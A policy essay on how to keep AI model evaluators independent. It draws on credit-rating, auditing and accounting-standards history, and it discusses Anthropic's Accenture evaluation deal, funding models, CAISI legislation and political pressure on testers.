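Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold the right to the repayments in layers. The bottom layer took the first losses, so the top layer would lose money only if a great many borrowers stopped paying. A bank wanted the top layer to be as large as possible and to have the highest rating, AAA. Kalkar and colleagues note that if one rating agency refused to give a AAA, the bank could go to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006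 were later downgraded.

There is good evidence that who pays for a rating affects it. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared ratings of the same corporate bonds from a period in the 1970s when Moody's charged borrowers and S&P still charged investors. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's, but they rose and the difference disappeared after S&P began charging borrowers in 1974. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 complex debt securities from the years before the financial crisis. They found that a leading agency often made the AAA layer larger than its own model's calculations supported, and that the securities with the biggest adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

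Others put more of the blame on the mathematics. In *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009), Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford showed that layering magnifies small errors, so slightly underestimating defaults can make a risky security look safe. An agency with no conflict of interest could have made that mistake. Regulators also increased demand for high ratings by using the agencies' grades to limit what banks and other institutions could hold. And issuers had paid for corporate bond ratings for more than three decades without a comparable disaster.

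In 2010 the economist Lawrence White offered a plausible explanation for that difference. Thousands of companies issued ordinary bonds, so a rating agency could risk losing one of them as a client. A handful of banks brought most of the mortgage deals and could threaten to take away a lot of profitable business. Evaluators of frontier AI have even fewer potential clients. Uncertain methods probably made the conflict of interest worse, because it is hard to prove that a rating was dishonest when honest raters could disagree widely. AI evaluation methods are also uncertain, so dishonest judgments would be similarly hard to prove.

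More competition among credit rating agencies would not necessarily have helped. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), found that ratings from Moody's and S&P became more generous and less informative as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Plans to license many AI evaluators and let developers choose among them may carry the same risk.

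In May 2010 the US Senate voted for an amendment by Al Franken under which a board would have assigned rating agencies to rate these securities. The final law replaced it with a study by the SEC, which never set up such a system. Issuers generally still choose their raters.

### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that Accenture, a large consultancy, would embed evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will try to make models misbehave, assess whether they act as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity", which could include hiring and software as well as evaluations. Even so, $200 million a year from either company would be 20 times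 CAISI's annual budget.

Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. It said pooled or government money would be better, but that neither was available yet (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Its candour is welcome, but Anthropic still controls the payments.

Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. According to Anthropic (2025), they formed a joint business group in December 2025 to sell services built around Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. Stanciuc writes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

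In October, Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture can reasonably answer the concern about fees, since it takes in roughly $70 billion a year and could survive losing Anthropic, unlike a small evaluator with one big client. But the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published the same day as the partnership, says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and Accenture clearly does. The Forum's members may compete with Accenture for this work, but their condition is sensible.

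Accenture's sales of Claude services create a bigger conflict of interest than its evaluation fees. If Faculty found a serious danger in Claude, Accenture might have to warn clients about a product it had helped them install. Separate managers for evaluation and sales would help somewhat, but the managers would still answer to the same shareholders.

Unlike the other evaluators, Accenture comes from outside the circle of charities and research groups that Bak-Coleman criticises, and it knows how ordinary businesses use AI. Anthropic has also begun talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face. With several evaluators, Anthropic could let METR rerun a random sample of Accenture's tests and publish any differences. Accenture would then risk more by writing a lenient report.

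### Who can cut off the money

An evaluator's independence depends heavily on who can stop paying it after a bad report.

| Funding | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can cut off the money |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment by the developer | The developer | The developer |
| Compulsory pooled fund | A committee independent of the developers | The legislature, or the body that approves the fund's budget |
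| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to support; developers decide whom to admit | The donors |
| Trust funded in advance by developers | Trustees, if the trust's rules say so | Nobody until the money runs low, then the developers |

The pooled fund is the most detailed of these proposals. Under the plan from Kalkar and colleagues, a law would make AI companies pay fees in advance, with larger fees for more complex evaluations. Qualified evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a test plan. A committee would reject technically inadequate bids before comparing prices. The developer could object to the chosen evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

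The fund would pay the evaluator as it completed agreed stages of the work, and would never see the findings. Evaluators would earn no more for a favourable report or for finding more failures. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto its use. This is close to the Gujarat system, and would remove most of the financial incentive to write a lenient report.

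A fund whose committee assigns work to evaluators would also be worth capturing. Whoever controlled the committee could deny work to a critical evaluator, so its members would need fixed terms and the fund would need to publish its reasons for each assignment. Compulsory fees can also give industry some influence. Kalkar and colleagues cite the fees that drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration since 1992. Congress has to renew those fees every five years, and the agency negotiates with the industry before each renewal. A permanent fee would be safer because it would not require these negotiations.

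Britain's Financial Conduct Authority handles individual problems more simply. It can order a financial firm to undergo an outside review and choose the reviewer itself, while the firm pays. A government could do the same after an AI incident without first setting up a fund. This method would do little for routine testing, because someone has to suspect a problem before ordering a review.

Philanthropy already supports good work, and recent funding commitments to METR are about seven times CAISI's annual budget. Developers cannot withdraw this money, but donors can lose interest or change their priorities. Some may also have a stake in the result. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Requiring evaluators to publish their large donors' holdings would help and cost little. It would not broaden the range of beliefs among evaluators,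 since donors naturally support people who share their concerns.

A trust funds Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on what users may post. Meta initially put in $130 million to cover six years and cannot take the money back. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone ends a contract early. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta for more money. Its members risk less by annoying Meta in the first year of a funding period than in the last.

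All of these designs need a ban on consulting, even though the ban itself raises no money. After Enron, Congress barred audit firms from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly stop evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, including help in fixing the problems they find. The ban should also stop evaluators from selling a developer's products to others, because that is the main conflict of interest at Accenture.

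Until a law creates a pooled fund, developers could set up a permanent endowment. The $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest would provide $40 million a year if the endowment spent 4% of its value annually. That is less than the $200 million a year implied by the current plan, but Anthropic could not stop the payments after a bad report, although it could still deny the evaluators access.

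## What survives a change of administration

An endowment could pay evaluators for decades, but to outlast a president, a testing programme also needs staff, methods, agreements with developers and usually some legal authority. It needs enough trust from both political parties that the next administration does not scrap it.

American policy can change between elections too. In May 2026, Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* quoted a critic who feared that evaluations would become "another political tool" for the White House.

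### What an agency and a private body can each keep

CAISI's testing has already survived one change of president. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer in the summer of 2026 that it was still testing and studying frontier models, as it had under Biden. By then it had stopped publishing reports and lost much of its influence. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's export order in June, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision.

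An agency's staff are vulnerable. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. The federal cybersecurity agency, one of three building the classified hacking tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. Private bodies lose staff too. FINRA's staff fell by about 12% during 2025, while Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reports a 15% fall at the SEC. A president cannot dismiss a private evaluator's staff, but an AI company can hire them away.

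Test methods are the easiest thing to preserve, because nobody can withdraw them once they are published. Classified methods are an exception, since they would stay with the government if CAISI closed.

Neither government nor private evaluators have secure agreements with developers. CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the change of president, although CAISI later renegotiated them. A private evaluator's agreement depends on whether the company still wants to be evaluated, rather than on who is president.

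How secure a tester's funding is depends more on where it comes from than on whether the tester is private. A compulsory fee, like the one that funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, is safer than the money CAISI has to ask Congress for every year.

SAFA would have no legal mandate for Congress to repeal, but no company would have to cooperate with it either.

There is little evidence on which kind of tester Republicans and Democrats would trust more. SAFA's founders seem to have thought about the problem, since 李 lists possible leaders who served under presidents of both parties. But bipartisan support can fade. In 2002, no senator voted against the law that created the accounting board, and 23 years later the House voted to abolish it.

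### The attempt to abolish the accounting board

On 30 April 2025 the House Financial Services Committee approved a plan to close the board and give its work to the SEC within a year. House Republicans put the plan into a tax and spending bill, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025).

The bill was using a special budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a measure by a simple majority. The Byrd Rule limits that procedure to provisions that are mainly about the budget. Academics and former board members argued in a letter, *Dismantling the PCAOB Through Reconciliation Violates the Byrd Rule*, that closing the board did not qualify. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, agreed on 19 June. Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can’t remain in budget bill, Senate official rules* reports that keeping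 the provision would have taken 60 votes. It was dropped from the bill, and the board survived without a Senate vote on its merits.

The SEC then changed the PCAOB's board without any new law. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, forced out the board's chair, Erica Williams, and invited candidates for all five seats (Ho, *SEC Chair Atkins Seeks New PCAOB Candidates*). The SEC later installed a new chair and new members, a move some politicians criticised as contrary to the board's mission of protecting investors (JD Supra, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*).

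The PCAOB's budget for 2026 fell 9.4% to $362.1 million, and its chair's pay fell 52% to about $323,000 (Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the board was planning to close the office that represents investors. The board has also proposed repealing a 2024 rule requiring the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

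In November the board approved a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The budget is about 12% smaller than in 2025 but 35 times CAISI's annual $10 million. The board plans to overhaul its inspections so that it finds poor audits sooner, and to focus its investigations on misconduct that costs investors money.

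Being legally private gave the accounting board little protection from a new administration. The statute that lets it inspect auditors and collect fees also lets the SEC replace its members and cut its budget, and Congress could abolish it by passing an ordinary law. A new government is entitled to change policy, and it is too early to know whether audits will get worse.

### Gadinis's case for independent standards

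On 14 September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Three days later, in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) read the post as a warning about what any federal AI regulator would be like. The Supreme Court had ruled in June, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that a president may fire a federal trade commissioner over policy, despite a law limiting such removals. Gadinis concludes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, so an AI agency would too.

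Gadinis thinks AI companies already have much of what a regulator would demand, such as published safety frameworks and committees that can stop a launch. The companies lack a common written standard and independent auditors to check that each company follows it. He wants a private body to write that standard, as happened in accounting.

In 1973 professional accounting bodies founded a committee in London to write international standards. According to Gadinis, it was a club for its first 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise its standards unless it changed, and in 2001 the accountants made it independent of the industry that funded it. Its members became full-time, left their firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto over its membership, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies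 to use its standards.

This example is encouraging because no single government can abolish a standard that so many others use. But the club took 28 years to become independent, and only did so because a government regulator could withhold something it wanted. SAFA, run by the companies it sets standards for, would start out much like the club. Governments also give the accounting standards force by requiring them and punishing companies that ignore them. Gadinis's history gives good reason to keep the White House out of writing standards, but less reason to do without a public enforcer.

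Under American law, a private body with compulsory powers generally needs a supervising agency, and after *Slaughter* the president controls almost every such agency. SAFA could therefore have legal power over unwilling companies or be free of the president's influence, but probably not both.

Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2026) does not think complete independence from political control is possible or even desirable, because voters should have some control over such an important industry. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, he proposes that private testers do the routine work under a federal agency, with long licences that the agency could end only through a formal process. A five-year licence would outlast a presidential term. It would slow down a determined president and force the administration to give reasons, but it would not stop one.

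### How a government can press a private body

A president cannot fire SAFA's chief executive but can put pressure on the companies that can. In February 2026 Anthropic refused certain contract terms from the Defense Department. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, a label normally kept for foreign entities, and announcing that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic commercially. A federal court blocked these measures, but few companies would want to depend on winning such a case.

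The export order in June was another form of pressure. The Cato Institute (2026) writes that nothing had suggested beforehand that the government could use export controls this way. Wilf-Townsend adds that the order was based on no published standard and appeared to single out Anthropic even though its rivals may have been in a similar position. Stan reports that the president's task force also warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

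The founders might also try to avoid trouble by choosing leaders the president likes. They have reportedly contacted Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, about running SAFA. He may be well qualified, but if the job always goes to somebody close to the current president, SAFA will change with each administration almost as much as CAISI does.

Private testers would still be useful under this kind of pressure. In June the public had to choose between the government's undisclosed evidence and Anthropic's own defence of its models. An outside report on those models would have helped people judge whether the order was justified. Anthropic and two of its main competitors founded SAFA, so SAFA would not have been the ideal author.

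### When companies weaken their own promises

Companies can also undermine a voluntary body on their own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The Next Web reported that critics were still citing the decision in November. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, although it promised to announce any such change.

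A promise to pause is easy to keep until the company has a model it would otherwise release. By then its rivals may be about to release theirs, so the company has the most reason to drop the promise just when keeping it would make a difference.

A company that drops a promise may still act cautiously. Gadinis notes that in April, two months after changing its policy, Anthropic decided that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. But outsiders could not have relied on Anthropic to make that decision.

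SAFA might reduce the pressure to weaken safeguards, because a company gives up less by keeping a safeguard that its main rivals also keep. This would work only while those rivals were members. A strong competitor outside SAFA would give all three founders the same reason to relax a standard, and they could do so together.

Vague promises are even easier to escape, because a company can reinterpret them without announcing a change. The White House accord requires companies to monitor "key areas" of their models' behaviour, but 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that nobody had fully defined those areas by early December.

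SAFA's membership contract could make it harder for members to back out of its standards at the last minute. Suppose a founder's new model fails a test of its hacking safeguards in June 2027, two weeks before its planned release. The founder asks the other two founders to lower the standard, and they agree because their own models are next. If the contract applied a weaker standard only to models whose training starts after the change, the failed result would stand. The founder might then leave, but a 12-month notice period would keep it under SAFA's rules until June 2028, probably long enough to cover several releases.

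The contract should also require SAFA to publish any notice of departure and the company's reasons. Courts usually award money for a broken contract and might not force a company to let evaluators in, so bad publicity could be the strongest penalty. Notice periods would therefore work best with a company that still cares about its reputation for safety.

### Putting CAISI into law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish CAISI in statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, which he then withdrew. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money,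 so CAISI would still have to request its budget each year.

The bill does not seem close to passing. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

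A statute would make it harder to close CAISI or strip it of its duties, but it would do less to protect the center's independence. Similar text in the Great American AI Act would have the commerce secretary appoint the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Even under such a statute, an administration could have removed Burns after four days.

A duty to publish might protect CAISI's work better than rules about its director. Congress could require the center to release an unclassified summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days, and to tell the relevant committees whenever an official outside it asked for a change. An administration could still break the law, but a missing summary would be easy to notice.

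The House bill also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed the departments of Energy, War and State instead, because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. Energy looks like the best of these choices, since it has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But all these departments answer to the president, so a move might improve CAISI's testing without making it more independent. CAISI could also lose some of its few experts if they preferred to stay at NIST.

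The most ambitious bills would make political control of CAISI matter much more. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Any president would want a say over an office with that power. The other two main bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would have private evaluators do the testing, so a new administration could overrule the findings but would have more trouble preventing them.

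### State licences, several funders and foreign testers

State licensing would give private evaluators a source of authority that a new president could not cancel. Congress could still override the state laws, and a new governor could neglect them, so an evaluator would be safer with licences from several states. Having several funders similarly makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. If SAFA's three founders shared its costs equally and one left, SAFA would lose a third of its income. It could survive that for a while if members had paid several years in advance.

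Other governments can keep using testing methods after one country loses interest in them. CAISI's predecessor founded an international network of government testers in November 2024, two months before Trump returned to office. The network, whose ten members include Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, survived the change. In February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST now describes the American role partly as promoting American values and countering authoritarian influence, but the technical work has continued.

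These methods are still preliminary, and a shared method is of limited use to a tester without access to the models. Britain's AI Security Institute has access. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that CAISI found. With more than three times CAISI's staff and a much bigger budget, the British institute is probably the best existing backup for American government testing.

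Washington could cut off that backup, however. Another export order like June's, which covered all foreign nationals, could stop British testers from examining an American model without a Commerce Department licence. Writing an exemption for allied governments' testers into the export rules in advance would reduce that risk, though a later administration could repeal the exemption.
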